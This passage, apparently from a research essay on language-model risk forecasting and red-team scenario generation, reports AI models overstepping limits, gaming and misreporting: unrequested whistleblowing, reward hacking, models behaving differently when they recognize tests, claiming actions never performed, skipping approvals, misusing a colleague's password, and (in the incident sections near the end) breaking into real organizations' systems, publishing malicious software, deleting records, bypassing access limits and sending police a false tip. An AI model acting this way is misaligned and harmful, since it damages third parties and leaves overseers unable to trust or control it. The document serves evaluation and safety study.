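One experiment could separate several of these causes by asking a model, before and after post-training, which failures could happen and which happen most often. If sabotage dominated only the answers about what could happen, the wording of the question would be the likely cause. If it dominated both kinds of answer even before post-training, the training text would be a more likely cause. If the model gave varied lists before post-training but repeatedly listed ransomware afterwards, the cause would lie in post-training,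 and planners could expect repetition of one well-known disaster more than an excess of extreme ones.

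## Putting probabilities on generated scenarios

A dramatic scenario does less harm if it comes with a sound probability. A planner who sees a poisoned water supply marked "1 in 5,000 over five years" can treat it as a stress case and return to more likely problems, such as pump failures. Language models will supply such numbers, or words such as "unlikely", when asked. These estimates have their own faults, and a vivid description of an event can lower its estimated probability as well as raise it.

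### Rating the extreme version of an event

*Agents sometimes catastrophize* (2026), by the forecasting company FutureSearch, describes one such fault in agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agents searched a large store of web pages before each forecast. They sometimes analyzed the most extreme version of an event, correctly explained why it was unlikely, and then gave the same low probability to the whole event.

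One question, asked in mid-October 2025, was whether the United States would carry out at least one confirmed drone strike or airstrike inside Venezuela by the end of the year. The agent put the probability at 15%. It cited Russian-supplied air defenses, Congress's war powers, regional opposition and a force too small for an invasion. These are mostly reasons to doubt a major attack. On December 24 the CIA hit an empty dock with a drone and hurt nobody, so the answer was yes. The agent had considered a covert CIA operation but assumed it would not involve a strike from the air.

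A second question was whether international inspectors would visit any Iranian nuclear facility other than Bushehr in the last quarter of 2025. The agent put the probability at 7% because Iran's cooperation with the inspectors was collapsing. This was a good reason to doubt that inspectors would get into the bombed enrichment sites at Natanz and Fordow. But the bombing had spared about thirteen other facilities, and inspectors had been quietly visiting some of them since late August.

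The third question was whether Israel and Lebanon would publicly announce the start of direct talks by the end of the year. The agent answered 3%, assuming this meant formal peace talks between states with no diplomatic relations. Civilian representatives of both governments later attended a US-chaired meeting at the headquarters of the UN peacekeepers, and this counted as direct talks.

In all three cases, the agent judged an event by its largest version. "Catastrophize" is a loose name for this, since inspections and talks are good news. To see how much judging events this way can matter, suppose a strike on some country could take one of three mutually exclusive forms, with losses in arbitrary units.

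| Form of strike | Probability | Loss if it happens | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small covert strike | 12% | 1 | 0.12 |
| Limited strike | 6% | 10 | 0.60 |
| Large campaign | 2% | 500 | 10.00 |
| Any strike | 20% | | 10.72 |

A forecaster who pictures only the most dramatic scenario, the campaign, gives a probability of 2% when the right answer is 20%. This is a serious error for a planner who prepares by frequency, because nine in ten strikes would come as a surprise. It hardly matters if the planner budgets by expected loss, since the campaign accounts for 93% of that loss.

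A reader can just as easily make the opposite mistake, accepting the 20% but still picturing the campaign. That reader will expect a loss of 100 units (20% of 500), more than nine times the correct figure. A probability is of little use to a planner who doesn't know which version of the event it covers.

People make a similar error. *Quantum Probability Explanations for Probability Judgment 'Errors'* (2009) describes experiments from 2004 in which people estimated the probability of death from disease. They gave a lower figure when the question singled out an unlikely disease, pneumonia, and then added all other diseases than when the question was about disease in general, even though both questions cover the same deaths.

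### How common the error is

The three cases come from *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (2026), in which Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues had the agent forecast 1,417 questions. Expert human forecasters then reviewed 130 of the forecasts, made up of roughly the 5% with the worst scores and the 5% on which the agent did worst compared with a stronger system the team had built. The experts thought most of these forecasts were still good, but found significant reasoning errors in 24. Rating only the extreme version was one of five kinds of error, and the paper gives no rate for it because it doesn't count the kinds separately.

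Reviewing only the questions with bad scores also misses probabilities that were too low whenever the event doesn't occur. In the invented example, there is no strike 80% of the time, and the forecaster who said 2% then scores better than the one who said 20%.

The agent was a strong forecaster overall and the most accurate of the four the team compared. Its calibration error, the gap between its probabilities and how often events happened, was equivalent to about 7 percentage points. Newer systems are stronger, and by July 2026 Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* treated AI as already better than people at forecasting.

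The same agent could also overrate a dramatic outcome. In October 2025, during a Nigerian university union's two-week warning strike, the union's president said that the next phase "will be total and there will be no going back". The agent gave a new nationwide strike a 72% chance, and 75% on a second run. The stronger system put the chance at 30%, partly because negotiations were making progress and the union usually gives the government a few weeks' grace. No new strike took place. The agent had taken the president's threat at face value, and the vivid language raised its forecast.

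### Probabilities that don't add up

A planner might suspect that models are simply too gloomy, or too cheerful, about everything. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, set out to measure such a directional tilt. They wrote 60 short scenarios about everyday matters, such as a student preparing for an exam or a shop starting to sell online. They asked each model for the probability that things would go well and, separately, for the probability that they would not. The two answers should add up to 100, so the score for each pair is:

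skew = P(good) − (100 − P(bad))

If a model gives a student a 70% chance of passing and a 40% chance of not passing, the skew is 70 − (100 − 40) = +10. Cho and Koshiyama call a positive skew optimistic and a negative one pessimistic.

By this measure, 14 of 16 models were optimistic, with average scores ranging from +4.2 for Gemini Pro 3.1 to +16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash. Only Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7) were pessimistic. Anthropic's smaller Haiku 4.5 scored +6.1.

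These labels are doubtful because the formula can be rewritten as P(good) + P(bad) − 100, so swapping the two answers doesn't change the score. A model that gives the student a 40% chance of passing and a 70% chance of failing is clearly more pessimistic than the one above, but it also scores +10. The skew shows whether the two answers add up to more or less than 100%, but not which outcome the model rates as more likely.

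For six of the models, Cho and Koshiyama report the two averages separately, from a smaller run.

| Model | Average P(good) | Average P(bad) | Skew |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3 | 55.8 | +13.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2 | 55.5 | +9.7 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 49.8 | 56.4 | +6.1 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8 | 51.2 | +5.0 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1 | 55.6 | +3.8 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4 | 48.9 | −7.7 |

Four of the six models rated failure as more likely than success on average, yet three of those four count as optimistic. The scenarios have no true answers, so nobody can say which averages are right. But the headline result is better read as showing that most models overstate the probability of whatever outcome the question names. Cho and Koshiyama attribute GPT-5.4-mini's score to inflated estimates of both success and failure.

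If a model inflates the probability of whatever the question names, that is more worrying for someone working through a list of failures than optimism would be. An optimistic model would understate the chance of each failure, but this one would overstate it, because planners ask how likely a pump is to fail and seldom ask how likely it is to keep running. Asking both questions exposes the problem. If a model gives a 30% chance of failure and an 80% chance of no failure, the second answer implies a 20% chance of failure. Averaging the two estimates gives 25%, which resolves the inconsistency but may still be wrong.

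The same problem arises with more than two outcomes. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) asked two systems separately about each of three labels, exactly one of which applied. The probabilities added up to 1.14 on average for a system called Jev and 0.71 for Qwen3.8-27B. Scaling the answers to a total of 1 did not make them match the probabilities each system gave when it saw all three labels together. A planner who adds up separate estimates for a covert strike, a limited strike and a campaign should therefore also ask about "no strike" and check that the total is close to 100%.

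### What moves the numbers

Post-training shifted the skew in different directions depending on the model. Cho and Koshiyama compared eleven models before and after post-training. The skew moved down in all five Qwen models, by 5.6 to 16.2 points, and up in all four Llama models, by 15.2 to 40.9 points. In one small Gemma model, it went from −17.5 to +36.0. A correction that suits one company's model may therefore make another's skew worse, so a planner who changes models should check the skew again.

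Details in the scenario had a large effect too. Adding one sentence of good or bad news, such as that a founder had ten years of experience or none, produced a total swing of 20.5 points in GPT-5.4's estimates and 25.8 in Claude Sonnet's. Some change is reasonable, because a founder's experience is relevant evidence. But a generated scenario may contain a dozen such sentences, all made up by a model, and each can change the estimate as if it were a fact about the planner's organization.

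The five models tested for the conjunction fallacy committed it on no more than 10% of the items. The models did worse when evidence for an outcome grew step by step. In about three comparisons in ten, the probability they gave the outcome fell when it should have risen.

When the text stated a base rate, such as an acceptance rate of 25%, the skew disappeared. This was an easy test, since the model only had to repeat or subtract a number, and some of the 15 items were about dice and cards. The result still suggests a simple precaution. A utility that knows how often its pumps fail should put that figure in the prompt.

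A warning helped less. Cho and Koshiyama told GPT-5.4 that AI systems tend to be too optimistic and asked it to correct for this. Its average estimate fell by 3.6 points, which they describe as about a third of its skew of 10. That fraction is uncertain because the skew is the sum of two estimates, so it would drop by 7.2 points if both fell by 3.6. They tested only one model, and a warning about optimism is an odd correction for a model that also inflates the probability of bad outcomes.

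None of the scenarios involved a disaster, and all allowed reasonable answers between 20% and 80%. This seriously limits how far the findings apply to risk planning, where small probabilities matter most. Raising an estimate from 50% to 55% would change few decisions, but the same five points would turn 1% into 6%. It is unknown whether the inflation carries over to rare events. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) offers some reassurance, since it found older models fairly well calibrated for events with less than a 10% chance, though overconfident about likely ones.

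### Close on probabilities, far apart on losses

Cybersecurity offers a comparison on real risks. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, estimated how much AI could help criminals who attack small companies with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Their model multiplies four factors:

expected yearly loss = attackers × attacks per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

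Nine human experts estimated the factors in two rounds, with a discussion in between. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then did the same task in the role of five different experts. Each estimate assumed that criminals had an AI able to solve security tasks up to a given difficulty.

The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never differed by more than 15%. Their estimates of the other factors were often lower, by as much as 70%. These gaps multiply when the factors are combined. If a model matches the experts on the chance of success but gives half their figure for each of the other three factors, its expected loss is an eighth of theirs. In some cases in the study, the human experts' estimated increase in total risk was more than ten times the simulated experts'.

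The simulated experts also gave thinner tails. Murray and colleagues turned each estimate of a quantity into a distribution with this average:

mean = (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) ÷ 6

Suppose an expert's best guess for the loss is 1, with a range from 0 to 20. The mean is (0 + 4 × 1 + 20) ÷ 6 = 4. A simulated expert with the same best guess but a range from 0.5 to 3 gets a mean of 1.25, less than a third of the first expert's. In two of the study's nine scenarios, overly narrow ranges helped produce the strange result that giving attackers AI reduced the expected loss.

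The simulated experts were also inconsistent. Their estimates of how much an AI would help attackers sometimes fell as the tasks it could solve got harder. That should never happen, because an AI that can solve a harder task can by definition also solve the easier ones.

Murray and colleagues conclude that simulated experts may underestimate total risk. But nobody has observed the true losses, so the human experts may have overestimated them instead. Only nine of the 43 people invited took part, and they disagreed widely about quantities. *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026) also did not find models inflating the danger; they rated cybersecurity risks consistently lower than senior human specialists did.

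*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) put the same ransomware questions to panels of GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. Both panels gave probabilities close to those of the human experts. When the AI was very capable, Opus 4.1 expected a larger increase in the numbers of attackers and attacks than the humans did, while GPT-5.1 stayed closer to the humans' estimates.

Both panels gave surprisingly low figures for ransom payments, largely because, as with the Venezuelan strike, they answered a different question. The question was about the size of a payment. According to the briefing, 30% of victims pay, and those who do pay an average of $550,000. Lorenz and Fritz found that four of the five simulated experts on each panel multiplied the two numbers and started from $165,000, the average over all victims. Once the question stated explicitly what it was about, GPT-5.1 came within 6% of the human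 experts.

Lorenz and Fritz also checked their panels' predictions against the known success rates of AI agents on three sets of security tasks. Predictions from GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 were off by only 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average. When the team hid the names of the agents and tests, the predictions were nearly worthless. The accuracy therefore came from knowledge about the particular case, and a planner who asks about "a mid-sized utility" without further details should expect much less accuracy.

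Agreement within a panel is a poor guide to accuracy. The simulated experts' own ranges contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the set of tasks. In the ransomware study, after one round of feedback, estimates from different roles played by the same model differed by only 0.5 points on average, compared with 4.4 points between different models in the same role. Five personas played by one model therefore mostly reflect that model's opinion. A workshop report, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), recommends using simulated experts only within a structured process like those designed for human experts.

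### Tails that are too high

Thin tails are not a general rule either. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) gave models the start of a rising series of numbers and asked for a range of future values. One test used weekly measles cases in American states from 1928 to 1962, before the vaccine. Models saw 12 weeks of an outbreak and forecast up to 20 weeks ahead.

More capable models forecast outbreaks better two weeks ahead but worse twenty weeks ahead. The top of their range, the value they gave only a 10% chance of being exceeded, reflected the rapid growth they had detected, but most outbreaks peaked and faded. The same reversal appeared with COVID-19 cases, house prices and hyperinflation, but not when a series grew in a straight line before it crashed.

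In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 forecast Brazilian prices in the late 1980s. It noted that a currency reform could end the hyperinflation but still followed the trend, and its middle estimates were about seven million times too high. The same model had rated a drone strike too low, but this forecast was far too dramatic. In both cases, it mentioned the actual outcome and discounted it.

Telling the models what the numbers represented helped in some cases. When Merrill and colleagues named the country and start date of a COVID-19 series, more capable models again did better. Providing context made no difference for hyperinflation. Yes-or-no questions did not reveal the problem, because a forecast off by a factor of two and one off by a factor of a million can fall on the same side of a threshold. A model's good record on such questions is therefore weak evidence that it can set the severity of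 a stress scenario.

### Errors that models share with people

Asking several models may not cancel out their errors, because the models can err in the same direction. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) tested three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. All three overestimated the probability of "yes" by 7 to 14 percentage points. Questions on such sites tend to ask whether something notable will happen, so the models probably lean toward eventful outcomes, much like Llama's constant predictions of escalation for some conflict zones.

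The models' errors were also similar, with an average correlation of 0.77. If errors are equally large and equally correlated, the number of independent forecasters that n models are worth is:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Three models whose errors have a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent models (3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.77)). Part of that correlation arises because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every forecaster. Forecasters who each gave about 30% to every question would have highly correlated errors without sharing any particular bias. Averaging still helps a little. In the study by Liptay and colleagues, the mean of four agents' forecasts was slightly more accurate than the best single agent's forecasts.

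Spiro grouped questions by topic and compared the models' average error on each topic with that of Metaculus users before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The correlation between the two was 0.87, which is Spiro's best-known figure. A positive error means that forecasts of "yes" were too high.

| Topic | Models' average error | Human error before ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Economics | +0.079 | +0.001 |
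| Geopolitics | +0.074 | +0.068 |
| Health | +0.121 | −0.016 |
| Society | +0.167 | +0.133 |
| Technology | +0.249 | +0.250 |

Spiro infers that the models learned human biases from their training text. That is plausible, but the 0.87 correlation is based on only five pairs of numbers and narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance. It also doesn't mean that models share 87% of people's errors. The result depends heavily on technology, which had only 16 questions in the earlier period. Without technology, the correlation falls to about 0.55. For questions that closed after ChatGPT's release, the correlation was −0.28, which may also be chance.

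If the inference is right, a model's agreement with a planning committee is weaker confirmation than it seems, because both may have absorbed the same news coverage. The committee could still be the better judge, since the combined forecast of Metaculus users was far more accurate than any of the three models.

### Reading a model's own likelihood labels

Many generated scenarios come with a word instead of a number. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) collects survey results in which people take "unlikely" to mean about 20% and "very unlikely" about 12%. These are high figures for a risk planner. A water utility with a 12% chance of a poisoning in the next five years ought to make preventing it the top priority. If the model's "very unlikely" meant one in a thousand, a planner who read it as 12% would overestimate the risk more than a hundredfold.

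A word like "unlikely" may not stand for a fixed number. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) cites earlier research in which models translated such words into numbers roughly as people do, but the model's prior about the statement shifted the number much more than people's priors did. So "unlikely" could mean a different probability for a burst water main than for a hostage-taking.

Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, tested the opposite step, from numbers to words. They gave nine models, most of them small, simulated predictions with known probabilities and asked them to choose from seven labels between "exceptionally unlikely" and "virtually certain". The models usually chose the same label when asked an identical question, but their labels did not reliably rise with the probabilities. The context alone, such as floods, cancer, restaurants or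 the northern lights, could also affect the choice. Giving the models the exact probability reduced the effect of context, but the labels remained unreliable. A planner is better off asking for a percentage and a time period, then choosing the word from the organization's own scale.

A probability needs checking even when it comes with a long justification. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) warns against treating the length of a rationale as evidence that a forecast is good. The format of the answer also matters. In the 2025 comparison with expert forecasters, two Claude Sonnet models that answered through a narrative prompt gave about 50% to events that happened 80% of the time. It is safer to get the estimate from a bare description of the event, before anyone turns it into a story.

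Even an accurate label covers only the scenario as written. If a model marks the story of the dismissed engineer as "very unlikely", it may well be right, because the story needs five things to go wrong in order. But the planner cannot infer that intrusions into the control system are very unlikely, since most would involve a different person, a different route and less damage. Estimating the chance of any intrusion takes a separate question that spells out the mild versions. If the utility has a log, the estimate should start from the number of intrusions recorded there.

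Without a log, the model's figures are best used for rough sorting. They are more reliable for telling a one-in-three risk from a one-in-a-thousand risk than for ranking 4% above 3%. They also apply only to failures the model mentioned, so a set of scenarios that leaves out a worn bearing gives no estimate for it.

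## What a skewed scenario set does to red-team coverage

In red-teaming, testers search for an AI system's failures by putting it in difficult situations, which a language model can now write for them. A skewed model lowers the scenario set's coverage, the share of important failure classes that appear in it at least once, so more of those classes go untested.

Suppose a water utility wants an AI agent to order its spare parts, and its testers ask a model for 200 difficult scenarios. Most of them involve forged invoices, hackers or corrupt managers. The testers should also worry about dates, because the agent might read 08/03 as August 3 when the supplier meant March 8. But only one in 2,000 of the model's scenarios involves a misread date.

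If each scenario independently has a probability q of belonging to a class, the chance that N scenarios include that class at least once is:

P(included) = 1 − (1 − q)^N

For the misread date, q is 0.05% and N is 200, so the chance is 1 − 0.9995²⁰⁰, or about 10%.

| Class's share of what the model writes (q) | Chance that 200 scenarios include it | Scenarios needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
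| 0.05% | 10% | 5,990 |
| 0.5% | 63% | 598 |
| 1.5% | 95% | 199 |
| 5% | over 99.9% | 59 |

For small values of q, the number in the last column is roughly 3 ÷ q, so generating more scenarios is a slow way to improve coverage. If ten of the 20 classes the utility cares about come up constantly and the other ten each have a q of 0.05%, then 200 scenarios cover 55% of the classes on average, and 400 cover 59%. An engineer can raise coverage to 100% by writing one scenario by hand for each neglected class.

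A single scenario may still not expose the fault. If the agent misreads an ambiguous date one time in ten, the testers need about 60,000 generated scenarios for a 95% chance of seeing the mistake, but only 29 if they write the tests about ambiguous dates.

Real generators probably do worse than the formula predicts, because their scenarios are not independent. In the study by Fröhling and colleagues, the number of distinct risks leveled off after about 20 runs. If a prompt never leads the model to a class, q is zero and generating more scenarios will not help. Reweighting the results can correct the balance between classes in the set, but it cannot correct for a missing class because there are no results to reweight.

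### Gaps in lists that people wrote

Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, presented at a 2025 conference, give an idea of how large coverage gaps can be. They compared three sources:

- 37,401 mentions of risks by developers, from the documentation of models on the sharing site Hugging Face
- 967 risks named by researchers, from the MIT Risk Repository, which combines 43 published frameworks
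- 869 real cases from the AI Incident Database

People wrote both lists of risks, so the comparison can't show that language models cause such gaps. The researchers' figure in the first row of the table is what remains after subtracting the shares the paper states.

| Kind of risk | Developers | Researchers | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias, toxic content and technical failures | 81% | about 40% | 51% |
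| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human control | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Developers mostly wrote about faults they could observe while building a model, such as errors on long texts. They rarely mentioned malicious use, although fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone made up 15% of the incidents. If a red team drew 200 tests in the developers' proportions, it would get about one test on overreliance on average, and would have a 30% chance of getting none.

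Researchers gave far more space to effects on society, which were rare among the incidents. Rao and colleagues see this as foresight, since slow harms take years to appear and seldom make the news. They also say that researchers overlook malicious use, but that gap is less certain because people classified the repository's risks and GPT-4o classified the incidents. When the team checked GPT-4o on the repository, it labeled as malicious use 32 risks, about 3% of the total, that the human coders had put elsewhere. Different coding could therefore explain part of the gap between 17% and 22%.

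Compared with this record, the developers wrote too little about people who cause harm on purpose, which is the reverse of dramatization. However, the record overrepresents newsworthy events such as deepfake scams, so the developers' list may be closer to the true frequencies than the table suggests.

### Tests that a model writes as it goes

In automated auditing, a language model writes a test and also runs it. A widely used tool for this is Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025. An audit has four steps:

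1. A researcher writes a seed instruction, a short description of a situation to set up or a behavior to look for.
2. A model called the auditor invents the details. It writes the target's standing instructions, plays the user and makes up the results whenever the target searches a file or runs a command.
3. The target, which is the model under test, responds. The auditor adapts to each response and can rewind the conversation to try something else.
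4. Another model, the judge, scores the transcript for behavior such as deception, and people read the most worrying cases.

Skew can enter at several of these steps. People write the seeds, and Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes the company's process. The team brainstorms widely, including situations that are not yet plausible, and drops ideas that seem unlikely to be informative. It also suggests trying drafts on older models, which misbehave more readily. This is a sensible way to look for rare behaviors, but it favors scenarios that provoke them. Anthropic warns that absolute scores depend on how many seeds could provoke each behavior, a number it calls "largely arbitrary". A score of 0.2 for deception therefore doesn't mean that a model deceives people a fifth of the time.

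The auditor then fills in whatever the seed leaves out. Anthropic found that vague seeds led auditors to add unrealistic details, and that more background information in the seed often fixed this. Unrealistic details aren't necessarily dramatic, and no published count shows whether auditors would choose blackmail over a mundane error, such as a misread date, when the seed doesn't specify the failure.

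There is better evidence that targets react to the story around them. In one group of audits, Anthropic had targets work as agents for fictional organizations on routine jobs, such as summarizing documents for a meeting. Evidence of wrongdoing was buried deep in the files. Several models tried to blow the whistle without being asked, sometimes even when the files made clear that the "wrongdoing" was harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in candy.

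Anthropic suggests that the models' behavior may have followed narrative patterns more than a consistent aim of preventing harm. A company secretly dumping something at sea is a familiar plot, and a model can continue it without accounting for what the company dumped.

Follow-up tests support this only in part. The researchers removed one element of the scenario at a time. Whistleblowing fell most when the instructions no longer let the model act independently. It also fell when the organization's leaders were not complicit and when there was no wrongdoing, so harm did have some effect on the models' behavior. Removing an element labeled "Chekhov's gun" made the least difference. The label, from Chekhov's rule that a gun on stage must eventually go off, presumably meant a conspicuous clue or opportunity.

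If a story provokes a failure in this way, the test result may not carry over to ordinary work. The utility's agent might send documents to a regulator in a test full of secret memos and guilty executives, but never do so when processing real purchase orders.

### Plots that give the test away

A model can also recognize a dramatic scenario as a test. Some clues are flaws in the simulated environment, such as a user who behaves implausibly or a command that returns inconsistent results, and testers can often fix these. Other clues are part of the task, such as unusual authority or contradictory goals. These are harder to remove because many tests need them to provoke the behavior they measure.

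Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, tried to repair the environment. They measured success with the realism win rate. A judge model sees a test transcript next to a transcript of real use and ranks them by realism:

realism win rate = pairs in which the judge ranks the test as more realistic ÷ all pairs

A perfect imitation would score about 50% with an unbiased judge.

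The main experiment tested for reward hacking, in which a model meets the literal requirements of a task but defeats its purpose. The auditor asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to fix a bug without changing the software tests, one of which was impossible to pass. When the auditor invented the environment from scratch, the audits had an average win rate of 4.6%. When it could copy real system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model), real tool definitions and real code, the rate rose to 32.8%.

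The same materials left the win rate near zero for a more dramatic plot, in which the target received information that a newer model would soon replace it and had a chance to prevent the shutdown. Rewriting the seed to be more detailed and plausible raised the win rate to 15.0%, and adding the real materials to the rewritten seed raised it only to 19.3%.

More natural wording also helped little. A companion experiment tested for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. A tool that imitated real users' messages raised the win rate of the opening message from 23% to 47% but did not improve the win rate of whole conversations. The judge still flagged the harmful subject matter and conversations that developed too neatly, like a story.

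Language models can judge harmful content unrealistic even when it is real. In Kissane and colleagues' comparison of real conversations, Sonnet 4.5 ranked those with harmful requests as the least realistic and ordinary coding sessions as the most. Gemini 3 Pro showed less of this bias. A model with this bias may judge a tester's emergency scenario unrealistic even if it is flawlessly written.

The realism win rate depends heavily on how the transcripts are judged, though. Judges tend to favor whichever transcript comes second. In tests of shutdown and scheming scenarios, swapping the order changed the win rate by 30 to 43 percentage points when Sonnet 4.5 was the judge, and by 7 to 9 points with the stronger Opus 4.5. When the same judges scored each transcript separately, every test scored below every real conversation, which implies a win rate of 0%. When Sonnet compared them in pairs,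 with the order balanced, the win rates were 28% to 45%.

Since Kissane and colleagues also used Sonnet 4.5 as their judge, their 32.8% may be too high. The evidence that there was an improvement is stronger, because separate scores and the target's own remarks about being in a test also suggested one. But separate scores can be wrong too, since Sonnet sometimes confidently labeled real coding sessions as tests.

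### What recognition does to the results

A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in real use, so the test makes it look safer than it is. Suppose a target recognizes a share r of the tests. Its measured failure rate is then:

measured rate = r × (failure rate when it recognizes the test) + (1 − r) × (failure rate when it doesn't)

If the target model fails 10% of the time when it treats a scenario as real and 1% of the time when it recognizes a test, a dramatic set that it recognizes 80% of the time gives a measured failure rate of 2.8%. A plainer set that it recognizes 20% of the time gives 8.2%. Both figures understate the true 10% rate, but the dramatic set understates it by much more.

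The size of this effect in practice is unclear. In the experiment on reward hacking, the more realistic audits did not significantly change how often Sonnet 4.5 cheated. The older Sonnet 3.7 cheated slightly more in them, but the margin of error was wide. A model that recognizes a test might also behave worse, if it concludes that nobody can get hurt in a simulation.

A lower failure rate in a realistic test doesn't always mean that a model is safer. Petri's developers made the temptations in their scenarios less obvious and surrounded them with routine material. Several target models then took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, but when the team read the transcripts, it found that some had not noticed the temptation.

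### Different failures in quieter tests

Making audits more realistic also changed which failures they found. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) had the auditor draft several versions of each move, and a copy of the target criticized the drafts and chose the one that looked most like real use. When each target compared its own audits with real conversations, the audits' win rate rose from 10% to 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only from 2% to 7% for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 1% to 6% for GPT-5.5. The newer models could still identify nearly all the tests in these comparisons.

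The revised audits were longer, more gradual and less blunt for every target, but the targets reacted differently:

| Target | Failures in the original audits | Failures in the more realistic audits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Drastic acts that nobody requested, such as emailing a regulator | It raised concerns through normal channels, and its overall score improved |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | It often refused, because the audit announced the harm openly | It went along with harm inside routine work, often after noting the problem in its reasoning |
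| Claude Opus 4.8 | Shorter audits gave it fewer chances to misreport its work | It reported actions it had not performed and skipped approval steps |

The comparison between the original and realistic audits is the most direct evidence that dramatic tests can distort a red team's findings. The original audits made GPT-5.5 look worse than the realistic ones did, and they missed some failures by the two Claude models. Those failures matter a great deal in an office, where an agent that reports an order it never placed could leave a utility without a pump bearing.

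The revised audits followed their seed instructions less closely, especially for GPT-5.5, whose copy mentioned the seed's purpose in only about 9% of its criticisms, but GPT-5.5's improvement persisted in the audits that stayed on topic. Ahlqvist and colleagues also found that when they spent the same computing budget on longer audits with many branches, the worst branch contained more alarming behavior than the realistic audits did. A tester who wants to see the worst a model can do may therefore still prefer an unrealistic test.

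Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, started from real work instead. They took 100 public records of people using a coding agent, cut each one partway through and had an auditor continue it for up to three exchanges. The continuations tested three ordinary situations:

- The agent's password fails, and a colleague's working password is in a nearby file.
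- The agent has to edit a file that turns out to be locked.
- The user only asks questions, such as why a program is slow, and never requests a change.

These audits had a win rate of 42%, compared with 43% for the real sessions they came from and 29% for audits of the same situations built from scratch. Part of that success was almost guaranteed, since most of each transcript could be genuine. But the targets had only the conversation to go on, and in 900 audits none stated outright that it was in a test and only five raised the possibility.

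Average overreach was mild, at 1.4 to 1.5 on a scale from 1 to 10. Scores varied more by situation than by model. Each of the three models was the worst in a different situation: DeepSeek V4 Pro with the colleague's password, GPT-5.6 Terra with the locked file and Kimi K3 with the questions. A red team that tested only one of these situations would have named a different model as the worst offender depending on which situation it tested.

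Even these tests must be repeated many times, because the models misused the colleague's password in only 1 to 6 of every 100 sessions. At a rate of 1%, a tester needs about 300 runs of that one situation for a 95% chance of seeing the misuse at least once.

### Ordinary causes with striking results

Real incidents at Anthropic show why a scenario's cause and outcome need separate labels. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations during security exercises. Anthropic's September follow-up added a fourth incident. The models' task was to find hidden text on a fictional company's computer. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the connection.

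Some of the results were dramatic. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in the main public library of Python programs. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name similar to its fictional target's and deleted records there. Yet Anthropic found no evidence of goals beyond the assigned exercise, and concluded that the models had pursued the task recklessly and tended to explain away signs that they were on the real internet.

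Anthropic did not anticipate this in its tests before release, which had never included a security exercise with mixed signals about whether it was real and no intended solution within its limits. Neither condition is dramatic, but combinations quickly become rare as conditions are added. If three conditions each appear independently in 5% of a generator's scenarios, all three appear together in 0.0125%. A set of 200 scenarios has about a 2.5% chance of including the combination, and reaching a 95% chance takes about 24,000 scenarios.

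Even a set that perfectly matched ordinary use would probably have missed the problem. The three incidents disclosed in July involved six runs, which Anthropic found by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. A random sample of 200 of those transcripts would have had less than a 1% chance of including any of the six. Testers therefore have to look for rare combinations deliberately, even after correcting a bias toward drama.

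Once Anthropic wrote a test for the situation, the failure was easy to find. In a simulated replica, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and at that rate two runs would have a 96% chance of revealing the problem. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took such an action about 30% of the time, always after stating that the environment was simulated. They were right, so it is hard to know how they would act on the real internet. Their behavior fits the possibility that recognizing a test makes some failures more likely.

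Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes cases that had minimal real-world impact. Claude models worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on a browsing tool. In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on July 18 the model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide.

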